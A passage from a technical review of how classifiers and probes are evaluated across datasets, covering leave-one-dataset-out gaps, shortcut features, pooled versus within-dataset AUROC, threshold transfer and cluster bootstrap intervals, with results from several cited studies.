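| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded scores in the last row differ by 16.9 points. Official test sets didn't reveal the problem either, because they came from the same sources as the training data. The Llama probe scored 0.997 on them.

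Eleven of the 17 datasets contained only one class, so a classifier could label their prompts just by recognising the source. But accuracy was also 12.5 points lower under leave-one-dataset-out on five datasets with a reasonable mix of both classes. The loss varied so much between datasets that an average would be a poor guide to any particular new one. On one mixed dataset, accuracy fell from 94.5% on the official test set to 69.1% when the dataset was left out, while on another it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. When one entirely malicious dataset was left out, accuracy on it was 98.9% with Llama and 0% with the smaller Qwen model.

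Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets each prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time, and always choosing the largest dataset about 14%. This classifier used a different representation of the activations from the one used for the scores in the table. On the same activations as the main Llama probe, accuracy was 89.1%, which is still high enough that a probe could easily rely on the prompt's source instead of learning the task.

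To find features that depended on particular datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's activations as a small number of active features drawn from a very large set. Ideally each feature corresponds to one concept. If w_j is feature j's weight in a classifier trained on everything, and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is left out, the feature's retention is

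$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Suppose a feature that responds to email headers has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier. When datasets are left out one at a time, its weight mostly stays between 1.8 and 2.1, but it falls to 0.1 without the email dataset. Its retention is therefore 0.1/2.0, or 0.05. Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts, which made 14 of the 50 highest-weighted features shortcuts for Llama and 22 of 50 for Gemma. The Llama count is sensitive to the cut-off: it would be 7 with a cut-off of 0.3 and 28 with 0.7.

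A legitimate feature can also have low retention. If HotpotQA were the only training dataset with comparison questions, a feature for handling them could lose its weight when HotpotQA was left out. The measure also works only if features keep their meaning from one training run to the next. Fine-tuning changes a cross-encoder's internal features in every run, so its weights can't be compared directly.

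Removing all 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier barely changed its score. Fomin reports the change as −0.1 points of pooled AUROC in the main text, and as a fall from 0.867 to 0.866 in the average AUROC of the mixed datasets in the appendix. Fomin attributes the small change to other features carrying much the same information, and so doesn't claim that the identified shortcuts caused the gap. None of the seven attempted repairs closed the gap.

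Some of the gap may not come from shortcuts, because leaving out a dataset can remove the only training examples of some kind of prompt as well as the dataset's source traces. Even a classifier that had learned only legitimate features would then lose accuracy. When Fomin left out whole categories of prompts, pooled AUROC fell by another 2.8 points. Accuracy on one category with two closely related datasets fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so the classifier had learned much of what it used on each dataset from the other.

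### Measuring the inflation

In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) made a tighter comparison using detectors of unfamiliar images. Such a detector uses an image classifier's activations to score how much a new image differs from the classifier's training images. Researchers often adjust the detector on sample datasets of unfamiliar images, then test it on other images from the same datasets. The detector may therefore learn to recognise those datasets instead of unfamiliarity in general.

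Lee and Kang split each unfamiliar dataset t into two halves. In the within protocol, they fitted the detector on the first half of t and tested it on the second. In the hold-out protocol, they fitted it on the first halves of all the other datasets and tested it on the same second half of t. The familiar images were the same in both. Writing w(t) and h(t) for the two AUROCs and T for the set of unfamiliar datasets, the inflation is the average difference:

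$$I = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \bigl(w(t) - h(t)\bigr)$$

They averaged results over 11 image classifiers trained on ImageNet and tested on five unfamiliar datasets, and over six architectures trained on the smaller CIFAR-100 and tested on six unfamiliar datasets. The scores are AUROC × 100.

| Fitted part of the detector | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, hold-out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, hold-out |
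|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant, tuned on the target dataset | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| Ridge fit on 13 summary scores | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Ridge fit on full features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

On the full features, a ridge fit (a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights) appears to improve on the unfitted detector by 9.78 points on ImageNet, but the gain falls to 2.52 points on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.67 points becomes a loss of 6.14. Anyone relying on the within protocol would have chosen the detector that did worst on new data.

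The difference is even larger when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. The ImageNet ridge fit then accepted 4.98% of unfamiliar images in the within protocol and 35.32% in the hold-out protocol.

Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain this. When Lee and Kang kept the 13 summary scores as input and increased the number of fitted weights from 13 to 540,000, the hold-out score on ImageNet hardly changed (90.15 to 89.81) and the inflation rose only from 1.94 to 3.55. The input mattered more. They described each image by its distances to the average image of every class, either in a fixed order or sorted by size. Sorting keeps the same numbers but removes the information about which classes an image resembles. The inflation on ImageNet was 8.33 with the fixed order and 3.11 with the sorted list. A fit could evidently use the classes that a dataset's images resembled, much as a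 text classifier could use the most common topics in a question set. This control is also better evidence for a dataset-specific cue than the gap alone, which could partly reflect kinds of images missing from the training data.

For linear detectors, the loss has a simple formula. Let Δ_t be the shift in average features from familiar images to dataset t, scaled by how much the features normally vary. A detector fitted on t points along Δ_t, while one fitted on the other datasets points along their average shift. If the angle between the two directions is θ_t, then

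$$d'_{\text{within}} - d'_{\text{hold-out}} = \lVert \Delta_t \rVert\,(1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

where d' is the distance between the average scores of familiar and unfamiliar images, in standard deviations. If the shift has length 2 and the angle is 60 degrees, whose cosine is 0.5, then d' falls from 2 to 1. For normally distributed scores, that takes the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.76. Across 274 combinations of ImageNet classifier and input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured inflation. It assumes that the features vary in the same way in familiar and unfamiliar images, and it applies to neural networks only by analogy.

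The same experiments compare the two hold-out designs. With distances in the fixed order, fitting on one other dataset at a time gave an average of 84.80 on ImageNet, the average of the off-diagonal cells in a transfer matrix. Fitting on all four others, as in leave-one-dataset-out, gave 90.11. On CIFAR-100, the same change raised the result from 67.02 to 76.12. The inflation was still falling when Lee and Kang had no more datasets to add, so further sources might have helped more.

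Tuning on the designated validation dataset did not inflate scores on average. Benchmarks for these detectors designate one unfamiliar dataset for validation, and researchers use it to set a single constant before testing on all the datasets. Lee and Kang compared this with setting the constant on the other test datasets, and the difference was −0.02 points on ImageNet and +0.01 on CIFAR-100. Tuning the same constant on the target dataset itself had inflated scores by 0.52 and 1.53 points.

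There are two reasons for the difference. A single constant can encode little about one dataset, and for most targets the constant is chosen on a different dataset, so the target is already held out. The average isn't a completely clean hold-out, because the designated dataset used to choose the constant is also one of the five or six test sets. The result supports choosing one number on a separate dataset, but it doesn't justify fitting a larger model that way or choosing even one number on the target.

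### Choices that use the target dataset

A developer can leave a dataset out of training and still let its labels influence the result. Lee and Kang call this "oracle selection", a term they take from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who in 2021 asked researchers to disclose any choice made with the test data.

For probes, the layer is the most tempting choice to make using target labels. Kamiński and colleagues first used the layer with the best average within-dataset score across four datasets, so labels from every target influenced the choice. By a rule they had fixed beforehand, probes from four of six language models failed to transfer. When they chose the layer using only the training dataset, all six failed. Adding two more datasets to the average also changed the chosen layer for three models, and the range of transfer scores between mathematics problems and SQuAD 2.0 widened from 0.66–0.94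 to 0.38–0.94.

This kind of selection may hardly matter within a dataset, so its effect is easy to underestimate. Cho and colleagues checked their choice of layer with nested cross-validation, which keeps the examples used for choosing apart from those used for scoring, and this changed the results for two models by 0.005 and 0.026. But the best layer for one dataset may be a bad one for another. Fomin chose the layers for the Gemma and Qwen probes by their leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, so those hold-out scores are probably a little too high and the true gaps larger. Kamiński and colleagues also reported leave-one-out scores from the best layer on the left-out data, but labelled them an optimistic upper bound.

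Choosing the threshold on the target dataset has a similar effect on accuracy and F1, but not on AUROC. In Fomin's hold-out tests, the best threshold was 0.01 for two datasets and 0.73 for another. Using 0.01 for all the data instead of the default 0.5 would have raised F1 from 0.793 to 0.848, but choosing that threshold would have required the held-out labels.

When to stop training a fine-tuned cross-encoder is another such choice. Developers often save several versions of a model during training and keep the one with the best validation score. If the validation examples come from the target dataset, they may keep a version that happens to suit it. Shinoda and colleagues found that models can rely on different shortcuts early and late in training, so the saved versions may perform quite differently on a new dataset.

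A second hold-out inside the first avoids all of these leaks. Before testing on MuSiQue, a developer would train on four of the other five datasets, validate on the fifth, and repeat with each of the five as the validation set. The final run would then train on all five with the setting that had the best average validation score. Testing on all six datasets this way takes 15 extra runs per setting, one for each pair of datasets, because the run that leaves out MuSiQue and HotpotQA can be used when either is the test set. Comparing four settings would therefore take 60 runs plus the six final ones. If that is too much compute, a separate validation dataset that never appears in the results is a reasonable substitute.

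### Shared documents

All six datasets described earlier take some or all of their text from Wikipedia, so a passage in the target dataset may also appear in the training data. Official splits of a single dataset can also share passages.

Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCheck*, checked whether MuSiQue's training and validation questions rely on the same supporting documents. The training questions use 12,304 documents and the validation questions use 2,328, of which 196 (8%) also appear in training. Each question needs several documents, and popular ones support more than one question, so only 1,424 of the 2,417 validation questions (58.9%) share no supporting document with the training part.

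The usual remedy is to group related questions and put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, but the groups can be wrong. Han and colleagues first took each question's group from the start of its identifier, which turned out to encode the number of hops. The resulting 120 groups had little to do with documents, so their grouped cross-validation was in effect ordinary cross-validation. They then grouped questions by the titles of the supporting documents, which gave 18,534 groups. The score of a classifier that used only surface features, such as word overlap and length, fell from 0.608 to 0.568, so the mistake had accounted for more than a third of its apparent advantage over chance.

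Even correct document titles can miss a connection between MuSiQue questions, because two questions may be built from the same smaller one. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) describes the same difficulty with GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark whose question templates all derive from 100 mathematics problems. The paper's first split kept each template on one side, but most of the original problems on one side also appeared on the other through a different template. Splitting by original problem fixed this. For MuSiQue, the equivalent is to group questions that share a component question as well as those that share a document.

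A check for overlap between datasets has to cover all the training data. Han and colleagues compared the question identifiers, document titles and passage text in HotpotQA with those in the MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA material they had already used. They found shared titles in the first check, so they removed every HotpotQA pair with a supporting passage whose title had appeared before, which left 2,453 of 2,650 pairs. Exact duplicates also need to be removed, because leaving out one dataset doesn't remove its duplicates from the others. In Fomin's collection, 10.5% of samples were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts. Fomin expects that removing them would, if anything, widen the gap.

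Strict grouping can leave surprisingly little independent data. If question A shares a document with B, and B shares another with C, all three belong in one group. When Han and colleagues grouped 436 test records from 2WikiMultiHopQA this way, they got 30 groups, and the largest contained 76.1% of the records. They measured the effective number of groups as

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_g n_g\right)^2}{\sum_g n_g^2}$$

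where n_g is the number of records in group g. Thirty equal groups would give 30, but these gave fewer than two, too few for a meaningful confidence interval that allows for shared documents. Their HotpotQA set didn't have this problem, because they had selected pairs that shared no documents with one another. The price was that frequently used documents dropped out, so the remaining questions may not be typical of HotpotQA.

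## Reading the score within each dataset

A developer who tests a classifier on several datasets can compute one AUROC for the pooled examples or a separate AUROC for each dataset. The pooled score can be high even if the classifier can't tell positives from negatives within any of the datasets.

### Pairs within and between datasets

AUROC compares every positive example with every negative one, and in a pool the two may come from different datasets. Suppose dataset d has P_d positives and N_d negatives, and the whole pool has P and N. Write A_jk for the AUROC of positives from dataset j against negatives from dataset k. The pooled AUROC is the average over all combinations, weighted by their numbers of pairs:

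$$A_{\text{pool}} = \frac{1}{PN}\sum_{j,k} P_j N_k A_{jk}$$

The terms with j = k compare examples from the same dataset. Separating them from the rest gives

$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{between}}, \qquad w = \frac{\sum_d P_d N_d}{PN}$$

where w is the share of pairs that lie within a dataset. A_within is the average of the datasets' own AUROCs, weighted by pairs, and A_between is the AUROC over all the other pairs.

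Take the earlier pool of two datasets with 1,000 examples each and base rates of 80% and 20%. A score that only names the dataset, say 0.8 for everything in one and 0.2 for everything in the other, gives these results:

| Positive from | Negative from | Pairs | Share | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% dataset | 20% dataset | 800 × 800 | 64% | 1 |
| 20% dataset | 80% dataset | 200 × 200 | 4% | 0 |
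| Either | The same dataset | 2 × 800 × 200 | 32% | 0.5 |

The score ranks 64 of every 68 between-dataset pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.941. The pooled AUROC is 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.941 = 0.80, even though the score does no better than chance within either dataset. Raising the AUROC within both datasets from 0.5 to 0.6, with the other comparisons unchanged, would add only 0.032 to the pooled AUROC.

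With K datasets of equal size and base rate, the share w of pairs that lie within a dataset is 1/K, or 17% for six datasets. A dataset with a single class contributes no such pairs. If every positive comes from HotpotQA and every negative from Natural Questions, w is 0 and the pooled AUROC compares only examples from different datasets.

Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, give a general formula for a score that knows only each example's source and that source's base rate π:

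$$A_{\text{source}} = \frac{1}{PN}\Bigl(\sum_{\pi_j > \pi_k} P_j N_k + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{\pi_j = \pi_k} P_j N_k\Bigr)$$

It needs only the counts of positives and negatives, so a developer can compute it before training. For equal samples with the base rates of SQuAD 2.0's training set (67%) and MuSiQue-Full (50%), it gives 0.59, so a difference in base rates of this size offers a moderate shortcut.

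Polak and colleagues applied the formula to five collections of recorded speech from a total of 590 speakers. The share of speakers with depression ranged from 11% to 52% across the collections, and the source-only AUROC was 0.697. Classifiers on six kinds of speech features scored 0.629 to 0.725 in pooled cross-validation, but 0.434 to 0.475 on collections left out of training. When the researchers removed speakers until the base rates were nearly equal, the source-only AUROC fell to 0.501. For one set of features, the gap between the pooled and left-out scores shrank from 0.206 to 0.023. When they removed the same number of speakers without changing the base rates, the gap was 0.209.

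They also shuffled the labels within each collection, which preserves the base rates but removes any real link between speech and depression. An average gap of 0.060 remained, so the classifiers could exploit the base rates. That gap is much smaller than the reduction from equalising the base rates, and the intervals are wide, so it is uncertain how much of the original gap came from base rates.

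Subtracting the source-only AUROC from a classifier's score isn't a reliable way to measure its real skill, because the classifier may not have used the source at all. In this example, a classifier with a pooled AUROC of 0.725 doesn't necessarily have 0.028 of real skill. The AUROC within each dataset measures that skill directly.

### The AUC paradox

In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues, 2023), pooling produced a score higher than the score on either dataset. The researchers call this the AUC paradox, AUC being another name for AUROC. They trained an image classifier on breast X-rays from a US hospital and a UK database. In the test data, 0.9% of US screening exams and 31.4% of UK ones showed cancer. The researchers then trained two more models to reduce the shortcuts they had found:

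| Training data | US AUROC | UK AUROC | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exams | 0.838 | 0.892 | 0.945 |
| Cancers and non-cancers sampled equally from both sources | 0.861 | 0.918 | 0.920 |
| The same, but screening exams only | 0.882 | 0.919 | 0.905 |

The pooled score ranks the three models in the opposite order from the separate scores, so someone who saw only the pooled column would have chosen the model that did worst on both datasets. The US test set has only 102 cancers, so the differences in the US column are uncertain.

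In the test set, 77% of the pairs of a cancer and a non-cancer exam match a UK cancer with a US non-cancer, and only 22% come from the same country. By Polak and colleagues' formula, a score based only on the country would reach an AUROC of 0.876. The original model's overall AUROC was 0.945, so its AUROC on pairs from different countries must have been about 0.97.

Tsue and colleagues reproduced the effect in simulations. They drew the scores of negatives from a normal distribution with mean 0 and those of positives from one with mean a, both with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then A = Φ(a/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a second dataset they added a constant m to every score, which leaves the AUROC within that dataset unchanged. If the second dataset supplies a share p₁ of the pool's positives and p₀ of its negatives, then

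$$A_{\text{pool}} - A = \Bigl[\Phi\bigl(\tfrac{a+m}{\sqrt2}\bigr) - A\Bigr](1-p_0)p_1 + \Bigl[\Phi\bigl(\tfrac{a-m}{\sqrt2}\bigr) - A\Bigr]p_0(1-p_1)$$

When m is positive, the first term raises the pooled score because it covers pairs in which only the positive example comes from the shifted dataset. The second term covers pairs in which only the negative example does, and it lowers the score.

In one simulation, each dataset had an AUROC of 0.70, the base rates were 20% and 80%, and the scores in the 80% dataset were shifted far upwards. The pooled AUROC was 0.85. For datasets of equal size and a very large shift, the formula gives:

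| Base rate, unshifted dataset | Base rate, shifted dataset | AUROC within each | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Pooling can also hide real skill. In the middle row the base rates are equal, so knowing which dataset an example came from doesn't help predict its label. But the shift alone determines the result of every comparison between datasets, and half of those results are wrong, so the AUROC on those pairs is 0.5 instead of 0.70. A sufficiency classifier that gave higher scores to everything with long passages could get a lower pooled AUROC this way while ranking the examples within each dataset just as well as before. Equalising base rates prevents inflation, but the pooled score matches the separate ones only if the shift is also small.

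### When the groups are tasks or problems

The decomposition works for any grouping that puts each example in exactly one group, because every pair of examples then comes from either the same group or two different ones. Two studies from 2026 apply it to a language model's repeated attempts at the same task. A task that the model nearly always fails corresponds to a dataset with a high base rate.

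Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, studied classifiers that watch an AI agent at work and predict whether it will fail. In their example, one agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has a pooled AUROC of 0.90. Within each task, its AUROC is 0.5 because all ten attempts receive the same score.

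Their largest collection contained 80,036 attempts at coding tasks by three models, split into so many small groups that only 0.025% of pairs compared attempts by the same model at the same task. An oracle given only each model's failure rate on each task scored 0.9454 pooled and 0.5000 within task. A classifier given the first five turns of each attempt scored 0.686 pooled and 0.543 within task. Among attempts that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task score rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

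Whether the pooled or the within-group score matters depends on the decision being made. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded attempts under a fixed budget and found that up to 3.5 times as many tasks were solved when tasks were ranked by difficulty as when they were taken in turn. But stopping unpromising attempts early helped only once the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, and early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55. Similarly, a system might use a question's source to decide which collection to search, but to decide whether to abstain on a question, it needs a score that distinguishes between questions from the same source.

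Bulut (2026) derives the same decomposition in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* for classifiers that use a language model's early reasoning to predict whether its answer will be correct. If the test data contain one attempt per problem, w is 0, so even a very high pooled AUROC can't show that the classifier learned anything about the attempt itself.

Bulut reconstructed a published probe of this kind on public data with 256 attempts per problem. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. On the 22 problems with enough correct and incorrect attempts to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527). Probes later trained on individual problems found a signal that the original probe had missed, but mostly in three problems that the model rarely got wrong.

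Leaving out the attempt being scored can distort such a baseline. If nine of ten attempts at the same problem are correct, each correct attempt gets a score of 8/9 from the others, and the incorrect one gets 9/9. Every incorrect attempt then outranks every correct one, so the within-problem AUROC is 0 by construction. The right reference point for a score with no information about the individual attempt is still 0.5.

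Question-answering data can be grouped by question as well as by dataset. If each question has one sufficient and one insufficient set of passages, as in MuSiQue-Full, the within-question AUROC is the paired score that Chen and colleagues used in their cue audit.

### A wrong order or a wrong cut-off

A classifier can fail on a new dataset because it ranks the examples badly or because its threshold no longer suits them. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but more negatives cross the old threshold.

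Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found this pattern between groups of patients. They tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers, each a logistic regression on the output of an unchanged image model. Within each of two hospitals, no classifier's AUROC showed a statistically significant difference between racial groups. But when the groups shared a threshold, false positive rates differed significantly for 107 classifiers in one hospital and 54 in the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 false positives per 100 images without the finding.

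A text classifier can also rank examples well while its threshold produces far more false positives than intended. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports that a detector's average AUROC was 0.952 within 20 text domains and 0.943 across them, but a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate produced rates of 26–31% in the worst cases.

If only the base rate has changed, the correction is simple. The base rate is a separate term in the log-odds, so moving from a source base rate π_S to a target base rate π_T changes a well-calibrated score's odds to

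$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi_T/(1-\pi_T)}{\pi_S/(1-\pi_S)}$$

When the base rate falls from 80% to 20%, the odds for each example are divided by 16. A score of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes 0.36. Equivalently, the developer can keep the old scores and raise the threshold from 0.50 to 0.94. Neither adjustment changes the order of the examples, so AUROC stays the same. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) points out that if AUROC differs between the source and target datasets by more than sampling error, something besides the base rate has changed.

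An unchanged AUROC doesn't prove the reverse, since scores may have shifted for some other reason. A labelled sample from the target dataset is safer because it shows the error rates at each threshold, whatever the cause of the shift. The sample need not be large. By the calculations in Anglin's *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026), estimating a recall of 90% to within 10 points takes about 40 positives, and estimating a specificity of 95% to within 5 points takes about 93 negatives. At a base rate of 20%, finding 40 positives means labelling about 200 examples. The result should be reported on different examples from those used to choose the threshold. If the AUROC on the new dataset is near 0.5, no threshold will help.

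*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) reports that methods for checking summaries needed higher thresholds on one of its two datasets than on the other. Some classifiers are less sensitive to the threshold. *MiniCheck* (2024) uses the middle of the score range as the threshold on every dataset, and tuning it for each dataset led to similar overall conclusions. Most of the fact-checkers it compares give scores near the extremes, so moderate changes to the threshold affect few examples.

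A difference in F1 can come from the choice of threshold rather than the classifier's skill. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes an apparent F1 gain of 0.089 that disappeared once the baseline could also choose its threshold on source data. F1 also depends on the base rate. *HalluScan* (2026) moved hallucination thresholds between subject areas and found F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.85 where hallucinations were common, but 0.06 in an area where only 2.5% of responses were hallucinated. Labelling every response a hallucination would score 0.05 in that area and 0.96 in the area where 93% were hallucinated, so the low score alone doesn't show that the detector ranked the responses badly.

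### What to report

The basic results table gives the AUROC for each dataset, along with that dataset's base rate and numbers of positives and negatives. If the classifier will be used to make decisions, the table also needs the false positive rate and recall at the threshold that the developer chose without using labels from the target dataset. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues recommend reporting the pooled score, the within-group score, the gap between them and the share w.

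An unweighted mean summarises the datasets better than A_within, whose weights depend on P_d × N_d. At the same base rate, a dataset with 10,000 examples has 100 times as many pairs as one with 1,000 and would almost completely determine the result. But a mean can still hide failures. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, scored answers from Llama-2-7B by how confident the model was in its own words, without training a classifier. Their AUROCs for separating correct from incorrect answers include the following (CoQA contains conversations about a passage):

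| Score | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD | CoQA | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole answer | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Least likely token | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Least confident pair of neighbouring words | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Perplexity, which measures how improbable the model found its answer on average, works well on two of the four datasets and ranks answers in the wrong direction on the other two. Its mean AUROC of 0.57 doesn't show this difference. A report should therefore include the result on the worst dataset as well as the mean. That result needs an interval, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. If a classifier's true AUROC is 0.80 on all six datasets and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, the lowest estimate will average about 0.775.

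Small datasets also make the mean noisy, because each gets the same weight as a large one. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) averages accuracy over 11 datasets with only 495 claims in total, and one dataset has four claims in its smaller class. The interval for the difference between two systems was no narrower than the interval for either system alone, even though both were tested on the same claims.

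The usual way to get such intervals is the bootstrap, which draws examples from the test set with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval. The bootstrap assumes that examples are independent, but a classifier often gets questions about the same document right or wrong together. A cluster bootstrap instead draws whole documents with all their questions.

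For a score that is a simple average, such as accuracy, grouping questions by document multiplies the variance by roughly 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the number of questions per document and ρ is the correlation between their results. With five questions per document and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, so the confidence interval should be 18% wider. With 30 questions per document and the same correlation, it should be almost twice as wide. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals, resampling whole groups widened intervals by 11–27%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns that published intervals for reading-comprehension tests are probably too narrow for this reason.

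The cluster bootstrap is unreliable when there are few groups. Anglin's simulations used proportions such as recall, with an average of about 30 texts per group. With fewer than 20 groups, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time. Drawing groups and then texts within each group gave more accurate intervals, especially after adding one artificial group with one success and one failure. With only three texts per group, however, this made the intervals slightly too wide.

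Which groups to resample depends on the claim. To estimate performance on new questions from the same six datasets, a developer should resample documents separately within each dataset. To estimate performance on a seventh dataset, the groups are the datasets themselves, and six are too few for a reliable bootstrap. If the six scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, a 95% t-interval for their mean extends about 0.10 either way, however many questions each dataset contains. This interval also assumes that the six are a random sample of the datasets the classifier might be used on, which is doubtful when all of them draw on Wikipedia.

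## What happens when trained classifiers meet a new question set

Researchers first measured transfer between question sets using models that find answers in a passage, rather than classifiers. *MultiQA* (Talmor and Berant, 2019) trained and tested such models on ten datasets and found that training on several datasets helped with a new one. That year, the organisers of the MRQA shared task, a public competition, converted 18 datasets into one format and gave entrants six for training. The best entry averaged an F1 of 72.5 on the other twelve, 10.7 points above a BERT baseline.

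Sen and Saffari (2020) fine-tuned BERT on each of five question sets, including SQuAD 2.0, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and tested every model on all five. On each test set, the model trained on that dataset did best. These results only suggest what to expect from classifiers. More recent studies have tested classifiers directly, although few of those classifiers are cross-encoders.

### Fine-tuned judges of sufficiency

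Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, trained adapters to judge whether a passage is enough to answer a question. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a language model whose original weights stay fixed. They trained a separate adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on each of four datasets: SQuAD 2.0, two versions of MuSiQue, and RepLiQA, which asks about invented documents. Like a cross-encoder, the model processed the question and passage together, but it is far larger than BERT and was designed to generate text.

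The table gives each adapter's accuracy on 2,000 test examples per dataset, averaged over three training runs. The last row is for the same language model with a prompt and no adapter.

| Trained on | SQuAD 2.0 | RepLiQA | MuSiQue, curated | MuSiQue-Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.892 | 0.756 | 0.694 | 0.591 |
| RepLiQA | 0.694 | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.565 |
| MuSiQue, curated | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.942 | 0.569 |
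| MuSiQue-Full | 0.829 | 0.786 | 0.813 | 0.816 |
| None (prompt only) | 0.856 | 0.870 | 0.589 | 0.535 |

The adapters averaged 0.912 on their own datasets and 0.689 on the others. The prompt alone averaged 0.713, so using an adapter on a new dataset was slightly worse on average than using none. Luo and colleagues found much the same with three other language models, whose transferred adapters were about as accurate as the prompt.

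A high score on the training dataset did not predict high scores on other datasets. The RepLiQA adapter was almost perfect on RepLiQA but had the lowest average on the other datasets (0.627), while the MuSiQue-Full adapter had the lowest score of the four on its own dataset and the highest average on the others (0.809). MuSiQue-Full pairs each question with both a sufficient and an insufficient context, which may have forced the adapter to use the evidence. But this is only one adapter out of four, and it still did worse than the prompt on SQuAD 2.0 and RepLiQA. Sharing questions between datasets didn't guarantee transfer either, since the adapter trained on the curated version of MuSiQue scored only 0.569 on the full version.

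Half of the examples in every dataset were sufficient, so differences in base rate can't explain these drops, but a badly placed threshold could. The adapters chose whichever answer had the higher score, and on a new dataset that rule may favour one answer too often. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this problem from a poor ranking.

*Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Mo, Mo and Zhu, 2026) tested a true cross-encoder, which had some success on a new dataset. The system splits a multi-hop question into sub-questions and retrieves passages for each. A fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a relative of BERT with 435 million weights, then predicts whether the passages retrieved so far answer the current sub-question. If they don't, the system rephrases the sub-question and retrieves three more passages.

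The classifier's training set was 46,610 MuSiQue examples labeled by a prompted language model. On held-out MuSiQue examples, the classifier was right 79.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for a version that received only the sub-question and 50.9% for always choosing the more common label. The sub-question alone could therefore account for up to 45% of the classifier's improvement over always choosing the more common label. This is a reason to worry about transfer, because sub-questions are worded differently in different datasets.

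The classifier nevertheless helped on HotpotQA without retraining:

| Policy on HotpotQA | Share of sub-questions with extra retrieval | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No extra retrieval | 0% | 48.1% |
| Where the MuSiQue classifier finds the passages insufficient | 30.7% | 53.2% |
| Where the annotated passage is missing | 46.9% | 55.5% |
| Always | 100% | 57.1% |

Always retrieving more passages gained 9.0 points, while the classifier gained 5.1 by retrieving more for only 30.7% of sub-questions. If extra passages helped every sub-question equally, retrieving more for a random 30.7% would have gained about 2.8 points. So the classifier probably picked out sub-questions that needed help, although a test with randomly chosen ones would be stronger evidence.

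The classifier's threshold may have transferred less well. On MuSiQue, the classifier flagged 50.0% of sub-questions as needing more passages, close to the 48.9% for which the annotated passage was missing. On HotpotQA, it flagged 30.7%, while the annotated passage was missing for 46.9%. The comparison is rough because other passages sometimes contain the same fact. Mo and colleagues report only the system's answer accuracy on HotpotQA, so the classifier's own accuracy there is unknown.

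### Classifiers that decide whether to retrieve

Answer accuracy is hard to interpret for the same reason in the largest comparison across question sets. In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on each of six question sets to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B could answer a question without retrieval. They tested each classifier on the other five sets, using 500 test questions per set. The sets were the six described earlier, with the original SQuAD in place of SQuAD 2.0.

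Most of these classifiers take as input a measure of the language model's uncertainty, such as its average entropy over the words of a draft answer, rather than the question's text. A small model, such as a logistic regression or a decision tree, turns this number into a decision. The table shows four of the 27 measures, including those with the worst and best averages. Each figure is the relative change in correct answers compared with a classifier trained and tested on the same dataset.

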